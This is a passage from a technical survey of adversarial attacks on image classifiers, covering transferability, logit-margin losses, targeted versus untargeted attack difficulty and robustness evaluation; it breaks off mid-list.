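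κ has looked less useful on ImageNet. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 models and all 306 ordered pairs of them. At κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded almost every time on nearly all of the models. At κ = 40, it almost never succeeded on one small MobileNet, even though that model was among the easiest of the 18 to fool as measured by the size of the change. Su, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different ranges of the networks' logits.

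Su and colleagues found that a larger κ improved the transfer of Carlini-Wagner examples only slightly, and that plain iterative FGSM still transferred much better. They may have understated the benefit of a larger κ because they divided the number of transfers by all attempts, including those that failed on the source model, and a high κ produces many such failures. An attacker would do better to set κ in proportion to the source model's logits than to copy a value from MNIST.

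### Why softmax confidence is a poor guide

In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) object to the common practice of calling an adversarial example strong when the source model gives it high confidence. They prove two lemmas about softmax computed with limited precision.

According to the first lemma, once the top probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as 1, raising the top logit further doesn't change the stored probability. If one other class holds nearly all the remaining probability, this happens in 32-bit arithmetic when the margin between the top two logits reaches about 17, so margins of 20, 200 and 2,000 all give the same confidence.

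Ozbulak and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of an arctic fox and the classifier ResNet-50. They made three adversarial versions that ResNet-50 classified as a radio, all with a confidence of 1 but with logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among real photographs in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 23 for "radio" and about 52 across all classes.

The second lemma is that the top probability can fall while the top logit rises, if another class's logit rises by more. Suppose the target, a second wrong class and the true class have logits 10, 8 and 0. The target's confidence is 88%. If further steps bring the logits to 40, 39.5 and 0, its confidence drops to 62%, even though its logit and its lead over the true class have both grown from 10 to 40.

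To see how this affects transfer, they optimised 2,000 ImageNet examples on VGG-16 and tested them on ResNet-50 during the optimisation. In one version of the attack, they raised only the target's logit. Confidence jumped to 100% almost at once, while the logit and the transfer rate kept rising. In the other version, they raised the logits of two wrong classes together, always putting more weight on the lower one. Confidence stayed at about 60%, but the transfer rate still kept rising.

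The second version is a problem for κ as well as for confidence. When two classes split the probability and the top one has 0.6, the logit margin is only about 0.4, so these examples would also look weak if judged by their margin. But their lead over the true class grew, and that lead matters if any error on the second model counts as success. Ozbulak and colleagues liken their two-class attack to Carlini and Wagner's, but the two are only loosely similar, because the Carlini-Wagner objective pushes the strongest rival class down.

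The experiment limited the perturbation only by requiring valid pixel values. More steps produced both larger changes to the image and larger logits, so the experiment can't separate their effects on transfer. It does show that transfer can change a great deal while confidence stays the same.

### Fooling the source model well and transferring badly

In their 2016 work on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the attacks that fooled the source model most thoroughly transferred worst to other models, which suggests that confidence on the source model does not determine transfer. They attacked an Inception v3 network with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, then tested the examples on a second Inception v3 with different random starting weights and on the larger Inception v4.

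| Attack | Error rate on the source model | Transfer to the second Inception v3 | Transfer to Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step, untargeted) | 65% | 56% | 47% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 78% | 46% | 33% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 9% |

The transfer columns cover only images that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. They show how many of these the other model also got wrong, counting any error. The share that the second model assigned to the target class can therefore be lower than the 13%, but not higher. For example, if an attacker tries to get a dog classified as "airplane" and the second model predicts the wrong breed of dog, the table counts that as a transfer.

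Without the filter, the second Inception v3 misclassified 32% of all the least-likely-class examples, but such a network also misclassifies about 22% of clean images.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit, exploiting details of the source network's weights that other networks don't share. The size of the change may also have mattered. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, while an iterative attack can move a pixel up in one step and back down in the next, so its overall change is usually smaller. Kurakin and colleagues didn't record confidences, so the table can't show the effect of confidence on its own.

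They did find that increasing the perturbation budget can make examples transfer more often even when it barely increases success on the source model. When they raised the budget from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, while the number that transferred grew by more than 20%.

Later work has shown that iterative attacks can transfer well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common conditions. VGG-16 misclassified 54.6% of the untargeted examples made on ResNet-50 with FGSM and 36.5% of those made with its iterative version, consistent with the earlier finding that iterative attacks transfer less often. Adding momentum to the iterative version, so that each step follows a running sum of past gradients, raised its rate to 57.9%.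 A variant that also averages the gradient over several nearby points reached 84.7%. The three iterative attacks transferred at these different rates even though each fooled ResNet-50 itself more than 99% of the time.

### Losses that keep raising the target

Getting a second model to give one particular wrong answer is much harder than getting it to make some mistake. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, that ResNet-50 had recognised with 96% confidence. They used "church" as the target and reduced ResNet-50's confidence in "bulbul" to 0.0, but Inception-v3 still classified the altered picture as a bulbul with 87% confidence.

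Part of the difficulty comes from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the target logit has size $1 - p_t$ and so shrinks as the target's confidence approaches 1. Sign-based steps normally cancel this effect, but momentum can bring it back. In Zeng and colleagues' formula, momentum is a running sum of raw gradients. If the sum doesn't decay, one gradient from when the target had 50% confidence counts as much as 50 gradients from when it has 99%. The late steps then mostly repeat the direction of the early ones.

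Wang and colleagues' version of momentum divides each gradient by its length first, which removes this problem. Rounding can still interfere. Once the computer stores $p_t$ as exactly 1, the cross-entropy can lower the rivals' logits but can no longer raise the target's. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the margin soon stops growing under the cross-entropy, and that this limits targeted transfer.

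Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021), in *On Success and Simplicity*, used a much simpler loss, the target's logit with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t$$

The logit loss has a derivative of −1 with respect to the target logit at every level of confidence, so the attack keeps raising that logit for as long as it runs. The benefit appears in long runs of about 300 steps, according to *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024). A weakness is that the loss doesn't include the other classes' logits, so it falls when the target's logit rises, even if a rival's logit rises just as much and the margin doesn't grow.

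*Logit Margin Matters* keeps the cross-entropy and rescales the logits before applying it, in one of two ways. (A third proposal works with the angle between the network's last-layer features and the target's weights.)

- Temperature-based rescaling divides all logits by a constant $T$. With $T = 5$, the loss treats a margin of 10 as a margin of 2, and $1 - p_t$ goes up from 0.00005 to 0.12 if there is one serious rival.
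- Margin-based rescaling uses the gap between the two highest logits. If one divides by that gap, the rescaled gap is always 1, and the target's probability can never exceed 73%, however far ahead it is.

The best choice depends on the source model. The 2024 paper, by the same group, recommends $T = 5$ for ResNet-50, $T = 10$ for DenseNet-121 and the margin-based version for VGG-16. Having to choose is inconvenient for an attacker with a new source model, so the paper proposes a normalisation that avoids this choice and reports that it beats the logit loss.

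Zeng and colleagues went after the rivals directly. They had noticed that classes with high confidence on the source model tend to keep it on other models, and that the original class often comes back, as the bulbul did. Their attack has two stages:

1. For the first three quarters of the steps, the attack raises the target's logit and lowers the original class's logit, with a weight of 0.2 on the second aim.
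2. It then takes the ten classes with the highest confidence on the half-finished image and pushes them down too. Since some of these resemble the target (a jay looks much like a bulbul), the attack uses only the part of their gradient that is at right angles to the main one, so that lowering them doesn't also lower the target.

The comparison used the same settings for every loss: 1,000 images with random targets, a budget of 16, 200 steps, and identical momentum and image transformations. Each figure is the percentage of examples that the second model assigned to the target class. The last column averages all twelve ordered pairs of the four models.

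| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Mean of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 9.8 |
| Logit | 70.0 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 21.8 |
| Logit with suppression | 74.9 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 23.3 |

Replacing the cross-entropy with the logit loss more than doubled the average success rate, while suppressing the competing classes added only 1.5 points. The choice of models mattered more than either change. Whichever loss was used, at most 5% of the examples made on Inception-v3 worked on any other model.

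Attacking several source models at once helped more than changing the loss. When examples were made on three models and tested on the fourth, the average success rate was 58.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 65.0% with the logit loss. This makes sense if the main obstacle to transfer is overfitting to the source model, since a perturbation that works on three networks can't depend much on the quirks of one.

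### Targeted transfer rates in 2026

The targeted attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The table shows some of the attacks that used ResNet-50 as the source model. The "other models" are seven networks without special defences. Three are convolutional, like ResNet-50, and four are vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

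| Attack | What it changes | Success on ResNet-50 | Mean on seven other models | On an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Loss | 57.2% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| Logit Margin | Loss | 56.5% | 14.4% | 0.1% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | Internal features | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.2% |
| Everywhere | Input image | 99.8% | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| L2T | Input image | 100.0% | 77.6% | 0.2% |

During the attack, Clean Feature Mixup blends the network's internal features for the adversarial image with those of unrelated clean images. Everywhere and L2T transform the image before each gradient calculation. Everywhere splits the image into regions and attacks all of them, so that the target's features appear in whichever regions another model might rely on. All these methods make the perturbation less dependent on one network's response to one exact arrangement of pixels.

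Wang and colleagues' own averages are lower for L2T (56.6%) and about the same for the two loss-based attacks (14.8% and 14.5%), because they include ResNet-50 itself and five defended models. L2T succeeded 86.8% of the time against one of the defences, a denoiser, but less than 3% of the time against each of the other four. Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere as the state of the art among targeted transformations, but L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, does much better in their results.

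The benchmark can't establish that the loss contributes about 15 points and the transformations another 60, because the attacks differ in more than one respect. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories. The logit attacks also reached their target on ResNet-50 only 57% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a white-box attack, so the benchmark may understate how well they work. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, Zeng and colleagues measured 61.9% with the logit loss, compared with 22.8% in the benchmark at the same budget.

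Zeng and colleagues' comparison tests the loss more cleanly because they held the transformations fixed. The logit loss raised the success rate by 12 points on average. Transformations probably account for most of the rest of today's success rates, but neither experiment varied the loss and the transformations together.

The benchmark also tested the same methods in untargeted attacks, where any error counts, and targeted attacks, where the model must give a chosen wrong answer. When the untargeted attack used the simplest way to attack four convolutional networks at once, averaging their outputs, the four vision transformers made errors 54.4% of the time. The targeted version reached its target 0.6% of the time. For the More Bayesian Attack, which draws many variants of its source model from a statistical distribution, the figures were 71.0% and 40.7%. The gap between untargeted and targeted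 success is large but depends heavily on the method. The untargeted figures include some mistakes that the models would have made without any attack.

### A bound based on an ideal margin

In September 2026, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that a larger margin improves targeted transfer. They imagine an ideal classifier whose probabilities reflect what an image really contains. Let $\gamma$ be the target's probability under this classifier minus the highest probability of any other class, and let $D$ be an upper limit on how much real classifiers differ from the ideal one on average, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $\gamma$ is positive, the chance that a randomly chosen real classifier predicts the target is at least

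$$1 - \frac{2D}{\gamma^2}.$$

If a classifier doesn't predict the target, its probabilities must differ from the ideal classifier's by at least $\gamma$ in total. By Pinsker's inequality, its divergence is then at least $\gamma^2/2$. Since the average divergence is at most $D$, at most a fraction $2D/\gamma^2$ of classifiers can fail to predict the target. With $D = 0.1$, an ideal margin of 0.8 guarantees a transfer rate of at least 69%, a margin of 0.5 guarantees at least 20%, and a margin below about 0.45 guarantees nothing.

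This bound uses the ideal classifier's margin. An attacker can raise the source model's margin arbitrarily without changing what the image shows, and the bound then guarantees nothing about transfer. Jiang and colleagues raise the ideal margin by adding a second object, the "carrier", to the background. They report that transfer improves as the carrier looks more like the target class. In the extreme case, the carrier is an actual object of the target class, so predicting that class is hardly a mistake.

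## Are targeted attacks harder to carry out than untargeted ones?

An adversarial example that has to work on a second model is much harder to make if it must produce a chosen class than if any error will do. For attackers with access to the model itself, published claims seem to conflict. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones and leave them out of their study. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks "much weaker than non-targeted" ones. Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, noticed the disagreement, ran both kinds of attack on the same classifiers and agreed with the 2018 statement.

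The two sides rank attacks by different measures. Carlini and Wagner rank them by what the attacker achieves. Someone who can make a classifier give any label they choose can also make it give a wrong one, but the reverse isn't true. Kurakin's group and Lindqvist count how often a given attack succeeds, or how many errors it causes, under fixed conditions. An attack with a more demanding goal will usually succeed less often, so both claims can be true. The usual textbook view is consistent with both. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) write that targeted examples are harder to make because the target class leaves less room for them, and that they need larger perturbations and succeed less often.

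### What the 2018 statement refers to

Google Brain ran the competition for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. In the final round, teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and the organisers ran them on 5,000 unpublished images. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They had no access to the defences, so they relied entirely on transfer.

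An untargeted attack scored a point whenever a defence gave a wrong label, while a targeted attack scored only when the defence gave the target label. The same team, TSAIL, won both tracks, with 78% of the possible points in the untargeted track and 40% in the targeted track. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because mistakes that a defence would have made without an attack count for the untargeted attack but rarely for the targeted one.

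Kurakin and colleagues make the statement about weakness while explaining why they don't report "worst scores" for targeted attacks. An attack's worst score is its success rate against the defence that resisted it best. This was 0 for every targeted attack, whereas one of the leading untargeted attacks scored 34%. "Worst" here refers to the choice of defence, and the scores don't measure which target classes are hard. Lindqvist is therefore wrong to read the passage as covering "worst-case" targeted attacks in Carlini and Wagner's sense, which are attacks on the hardest target class. The 2018 statement is good evidence about transfer under a fixed budget, but not much evidence about attackers who have the model.

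### The nearest error is never farther than the nearest target

For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and any target $t \neq y$,

$$\{\delta : f(x+\delta) = t\} \subseteq \{\delta : f(x+\delta) \neq y\},$$

$$\text{so} \quad \min_{f(x+\delta) \neq y} \|\delta\| \;\le\; \min_{f(x+\delta) = t} \|\delta\|.$$

Every perturbation that produces the target also produces an error, and the minimum over a larger set can't be greater. The two sides are equal when $t$ is the easiest target, because every error lands in some class. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the same fact when they search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. In their framework a target only guides the search, and any misclassification found along the way counts. (This is also why some evaluations attack every class in turn.)

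The inequality holds for the true minima, but a real attack only finds some perturbation that works, so a weak untargeted attack can need a larger change than a strong targeted one. DeepFool is an untargeted attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on CIFAR-10, it needed a mean L2 change of 0.85, while their own targeted attack needed only 0.51, even for the hardest of the nine wrong classes.

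### How much farther the target is

Carlini and Wagner measured the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. Their attack always succeeded, so the averages include the difficult cases.

| Dataset and measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
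| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

On CIFAR-10, a random target takes about twice the L2 change of the easiest target, and the hardest takes three times the change of the easiest. On ImageNet, the factors are three and seven. The original table labels the outer ImageNet columns "untargeted" and "least likely", but Carlini and Wagner explain that they approximated the easiest and hardest cases by trying 100 random classes out of 1,000. If the L2 change of 0.32 for the easiest ImageNet case is the smallest among 100 classes, the smallest change that causes any error is probably lower, and the true gap somewhat larger.

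The gap also depends heavily on the norm. If the attacker wants to change as few pixels as possible, the hardest target on ImageNet requires changing about 108 times as many pixels as the easiest. If the attacker wants to minimize the largest change to any one value, that change is only 2.5 times as large for the hardest target as for the easiest.

In absolute terms, all of these changes are tiny. The ImageNet network takes images with 268,203 colour values, so an L2 change of 0.96 spread evenly is about half of one brightness level out of 255, and 2.22 is about one level. Carlini and Wagner write that they can give an image any desired label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel. That claim is slightly too strong, because flipping the lowest bit changes a value by 0.004 and their average for random targets was 0.006, so it can't have been enough for every image and target.

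A linear approximation helps explain where the gap comes from. Near the clean image, the L2 distance at which class $k$ catches up with the true class is roughly

$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_k)\|_2}.$$

An untargeted attacker only has to cover the smallest $d_k$. A targeted attacker has to cover at least $d_t$, and possibly more, because the target must also overtake every other wrong class. In the earlier example with logits 4, 1 and 0, class 3 is a third farther away than class 2 if both gaps close at the same rate. The number of classes may also help explain why targeted and untargeted attacks differ more on ImageNet, since the closest of 999 wrong classes is likely to be closer, relative to a typical wrong class, than the closest of nine. Nobody has isolated this effect in these experiments, and the networks and images also differ.

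Later attacks found similar ratios. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), the median L2 change for an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.13 untargeted and 0.40 targeted, again a factor of three. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it was 0.72 and 1.16. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) gives medians for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, including that one:

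| Network trained by | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.8 |
| Rony and colleagues | 0.91 | 1.38 | 1.5 |

So adversarial training doesn't remove the gap. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* also covers logit pairing, a failed variant of adversarial training for which the gap was unusually wide. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the median perturbation was 0.09 for untargeted attacks and 0.51 for targeted ones, nearly six times as large. Logit pairing's developers had reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, but other researchers later reduced that to 0.6%. Testing with targeted attacks alone would have made this network look much more robust than it was.

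### When a targeted attack only looks weak

Lindqvist's figures suggest a far larger difference. The 2021 paper proposes a defence, Target Training, that adds copies of the training images under extra labels, but the comparison below uses ordinary classifiers without it. The figures are the classifiers' accuracies under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the classifiers were right 84.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% on MNIST.

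| Attack | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% | 99.0% | 0.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 72.7% | 23.6% | 98.6% | 94.2% |
| PGD | 44.9% | 10.9% | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| FGSM | 46.4% | 17.6% | 96.4% | 90.7% |

Lindqvist drew each target uniformly at random from the nine wrong classes, so only one draw in nine picks the easiest class. Attacks with a fixed budget, such as PGD and FGSM, will fail to reach some of the other eight classes even when they can reach the easiest. When an attack fails to reach its target, the image stays correctly classified unless the attack happens to cause a different error. Random targets therefore raise the accuracies in the targeted columns, which is a legitimate reason for part of the gap.

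It can't explain the rows for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which has no fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner hit random targets on both datasets every time. Every hit is an error, so a working attack should push accuracy to about zero. An accuracy of 84.0% means the attack almost never worked. With κ = 40 the classifier did better than on clean images, which no success rate at reaching wrong classes can cause. A fault in the setup seems much more likely than a weakness of targeted attacks.

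The MNIST columns also look odd. FGSM and 40-step PGD give identical accuracies, and the classifier is still 90.7% accurate against the untargeted versions at a budget of 0.3. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, FGSM made a different MNIST network misclassify about 90% of examples at a smaller budget, so the table is weak evidence either way.

A genuine weakness appears when the attacker takes only one step. Carlini and Wagner let FGSM use any budget it liked and recorded how often it ever produced the target:

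| Attack and dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| FGSM, ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Iterative version, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Iterative version, ImageNet | 100% | 99% | 98% |

Su and colleagues found the same on 18 ImageNet models. FGSM hit random targets less than 3% of the time at every setting, and a larger budget made it worse, but ten iterations were enough for high success rates on all the models. A single large step often causes some error but easily overshoots a particular target. Taking ten steps therefore removes most of the apparent difficulty, leaving the extra distance that a targeted attack has to cover.

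### Whether the gap shrinks as images get larger

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, asked how this extra distance depends on image size. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet can't answer that, because the two differ in subject matter and number of classes as well as size. They instead took three sets of high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side:

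- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the class is the generator that made each one (ten in all).

For every dataset and resolution, they trained four network designs in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoiser. This produced 192 networks. Their attack takes small gradient steps with practically no budget limit and stops at the first success, so it approximates the smallest change that works. They measured the change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value, and recorded the MSE at which 90% of the attacks succeeded.

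Untargeted attacks became easier at higher resolution. For the most robust network at each size, the required MSE fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels. (The total L2 length of the perturbation grew, since there are 39 times as many values to change, but the change to each value shrank.)

The comparison with targeted attacks covers only the most robust network for each dataset and resolution, which is 12 of the 192 networks. The table gives the targeted MSE divided by the untargeted MSE. Its square root, in brackets, can be compared with the L2 ratios above, since MSE is a squared distance.

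| Dataset | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
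| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

An average target needs 1.5 to 2 times the L2 change of an untargeted attack, similar to the results on CIFAR-10. The choice of target mattered considerably, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found no pair of source and target classes for which the attack was practically impossible. On Food-30, the average target at 400 pixels required a change of about 3 brightness levels per colour value, less than the change of about 4.5 that an untargeted attack required at 64 pixels.

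Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the relative difficulty of targeted attacks tends to fall as images get larger. The evidence is decent on Food-30 and weaker elsewhere. Food-30 is the only dataset where the same design, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at all four sizes, and the average ratio there falls with each increase in size. On VegSeed, the most robust design changes after 64 pixels. On ResynthDB, the ratio is higher at the largest size than at the smallest. They attribute this to numerical noise, since the perturbations are extremely small. But the network also changes at 400 pixels, to one that compresses the image and then shrinks it to 224 by 224, which could matter just as much.

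All the ratios may also be a little too high, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size to get the smallest possible change for the untargeted attack but kept it fixed for the targeted attack.

### Why geometry might make targets cheap

They also prove a theorem predicting that the extra difficulty of a targeted attack, relative to an untargeted one, shrinks toward zero. The theorem extends Shafahi and colleagues' result on untargeted attacks. It treats an image with $n$ colour values as a point in the cube $[0,1]^n$, which the classifier divides into one region per class.

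1. Take any set that fills at least half of the cube. The points farther than ε from it fill at most a fraction $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of the cube, whatever $n$ is. For ε = 1 this is about 4%, although the diagonal of the cube for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is 111 long. Mathematicians call this the concentration of measure.
2. If the true class's region fills less than half of the cube, the wrong answers fill the rest. Almost every point is then within a distance of about 1 from an error.
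3. A target's region may be much smaller, say a fraction $V_0$ of the cube. Widening it by $\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ is enough to make it fill about half. Otherwise the points left outside would fill more than half, and by step 1 the target's region, which is farther than $\varepsilon_0$ from all of them, would have to be smaller than it is.
4. Applying step 1 to the widened region shows that almost every point is within $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ of the target.

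Targeting therefore adds a fixed length $\varepsilon_0$ to the guarantee, regardless of the size of the image. With $V_0 = 1/30$, as for 30 classes with equal regions, it is 1.04. Writing γ for the untargeted MSE, $\varepsilon^2/n$, the targeted MSE is at most

$$\gamma \left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n \gamma}}\right)^2.$$

As $n$ grows, the fraction under the root goes to zero and the bound approaches γ. For $V_0 = 1/30$ and γ = 0.0001, it works out as follows, next to the measured ratios for Food-30:

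| Image size | Colour values ($n$) | Bound, as a multiple of γ | Measured on Food-30, average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 3.8 | 3.56 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 2.2 | 3.17 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 1.5 | 2.92 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 1.3 | 2.63 |

(At the end of the proof, the paper states a looser version with a factor of 2 before the root. That gives 8.3 at the smallest size and 1.7 at the largest, and has the same limit.)

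The measured ratio falls much more slowly than the bound. This doesn't refute the theorem, which compares two guaranteed distances, not the distances that attacks find. But the theorem adds the same L2 distance, 1.04, at every size, while the extra distance measured on Food-30 grew from about 1.7 to 3.2. The theorem's argument therefore doesn't seem to explain why targeted attacks are feasible in practice.

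The theorem also requires every class's region to keep at least the fraction $V_0$ of the cube as $n$ grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable for an accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes. It isn't obvious, though, because nearly all of the cube consists of images that look like random noise, and training on photographs doesn't force a network to divide those images evenly among the classes. A moderately small region would matter little, because the bound depends only on the logarithm of $V_0$. Even if $V_0$ is one millionth, the bound is 8.4γ at the smallest size and 1.7γ at the largest. But if a region shrank exponentially with $n$, the extra difficulty of a targeted attack would no longer vanish.

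### Why the theorem doesn't cover real photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues raise a more serious objection themselves. The theorem's guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - U e^{-\pi n \gamma}$, where $U$ is the highest density the true class reaches anywhere in the cube. This probability is close to 1 when the images of a class are spread widely, because $U$ is then modest, but when they are packed into a tiny part of the cube, $U$ is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing.

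To find out which is the case, they enclosed the images of each class in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and expressed the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For Food-30 at 64 by 64 pixels, λ averaged 1.53, which makes the volume roughly $e^{-18{,}800}$ and $U$ at least $e^{18{,}800}$. The guarantee is then informative only if $\pi\gamma$ exceeds λ, which requires an MSE above 0.49. A change of that size moves a typical colour value by 70% of its range and would wipe out the picture. The targeted attacks on Food-30 needed less than a four-hundredth of that MSE.

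The estimates of λ are rough. The method needs more images than each image has colour values, and Food-30 has only 500 images per class, so flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies were added until each class had 30,000. The method also couldn't be applied to images larger than 96 by 96 pixels. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for the guarantee to hold, and λ rose with resolution on all three datasets (on Food-30, from 0.82 at 32 pixels to 2.27 at 96), so larger images make the problem worse.

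Tightly packed classes don't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal showed in 2023 that some packing of this kind is necessary, but their sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally intractable to check for real images. They leave open whether attacks get easier on larger images because of high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or the design of the networks.

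## Which attack measures a classifier's robustness better?

The attack that leaves the classifier with the lowest accuracy measures its robustness best, whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. A perfect untargeted search would be enough to measure it, because any wrong class counts as an error, including one that a targeted attack aims for. But real attacks miss some errors, so the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

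Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testers to use both targeted and untargeted attacks. They note that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted attack, even though the untargeted problem is easier in theory. The two kinds of attack usually optimize different losses, so their searches can end at different inputs.

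### What untargeted searches miss

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The errors were concentrated in a few classes. Of about 1,000 images that a network had classified as airplanes, the attack caused it to misclassify an average of 162 as ships but only 6 as dogs. Cars were mostly mistaken for trucks, and dogs for cats.

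"Ship" may be the easiest wrong class to reach from "airplane", so this pattern alone doesn't show that the attack missed anything. Better evidence comes from a new loss, Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds random noise to the resulting probabilities at every step so that the search explores more classes. Jitter is still untargeted, but it caused more errors than each of three established losses on all 19 networks. The gain over the best of the three was typically about half a percentage point and at most 13.8 points.

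Schwinn and colleagues also found that unusual confidence was associated with wrong robustness estimates. For four of the networks, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss overestimated robust accuracy by more than 7 points compared with stronger attacks. Two were overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.948, compared with 0.666 for the typical networks. The other two were underconfident and never gave a prediction a confidence above 0.51.

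As with defensive distillation, overconfidence can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy until the computer rounds it to zero. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that underconfidence makes the loss change too little from step to step. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because sign-based steps don't depend on the gradient's length. Another likely cause is that the untargeted gradient pushes each wrong class up in proportion to its probability. If the probabilities are nearly equal, it pushes all nine wrong classes up about equally instead of concentrating on one the attack could reach.

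An experiment on one of the underconfident networks fits this explanation. The network's accuracy was 52.3% under the cross-entropy attack. When Schwinn and colleagues rescaled the logits so that the largest had size 10, which makes the probabilities less equal, accuracy fell to 18.3%. The full Jitter loss reduced it to 7.5%.

### One attack per wrong class

A more systematic remedy is to run a separate targeted attack for every wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call their version MultiTargeted. For an image with true class $y$, it works as follows:

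1. The tester picks a wrong class $t$ and a random starting point within the budget.
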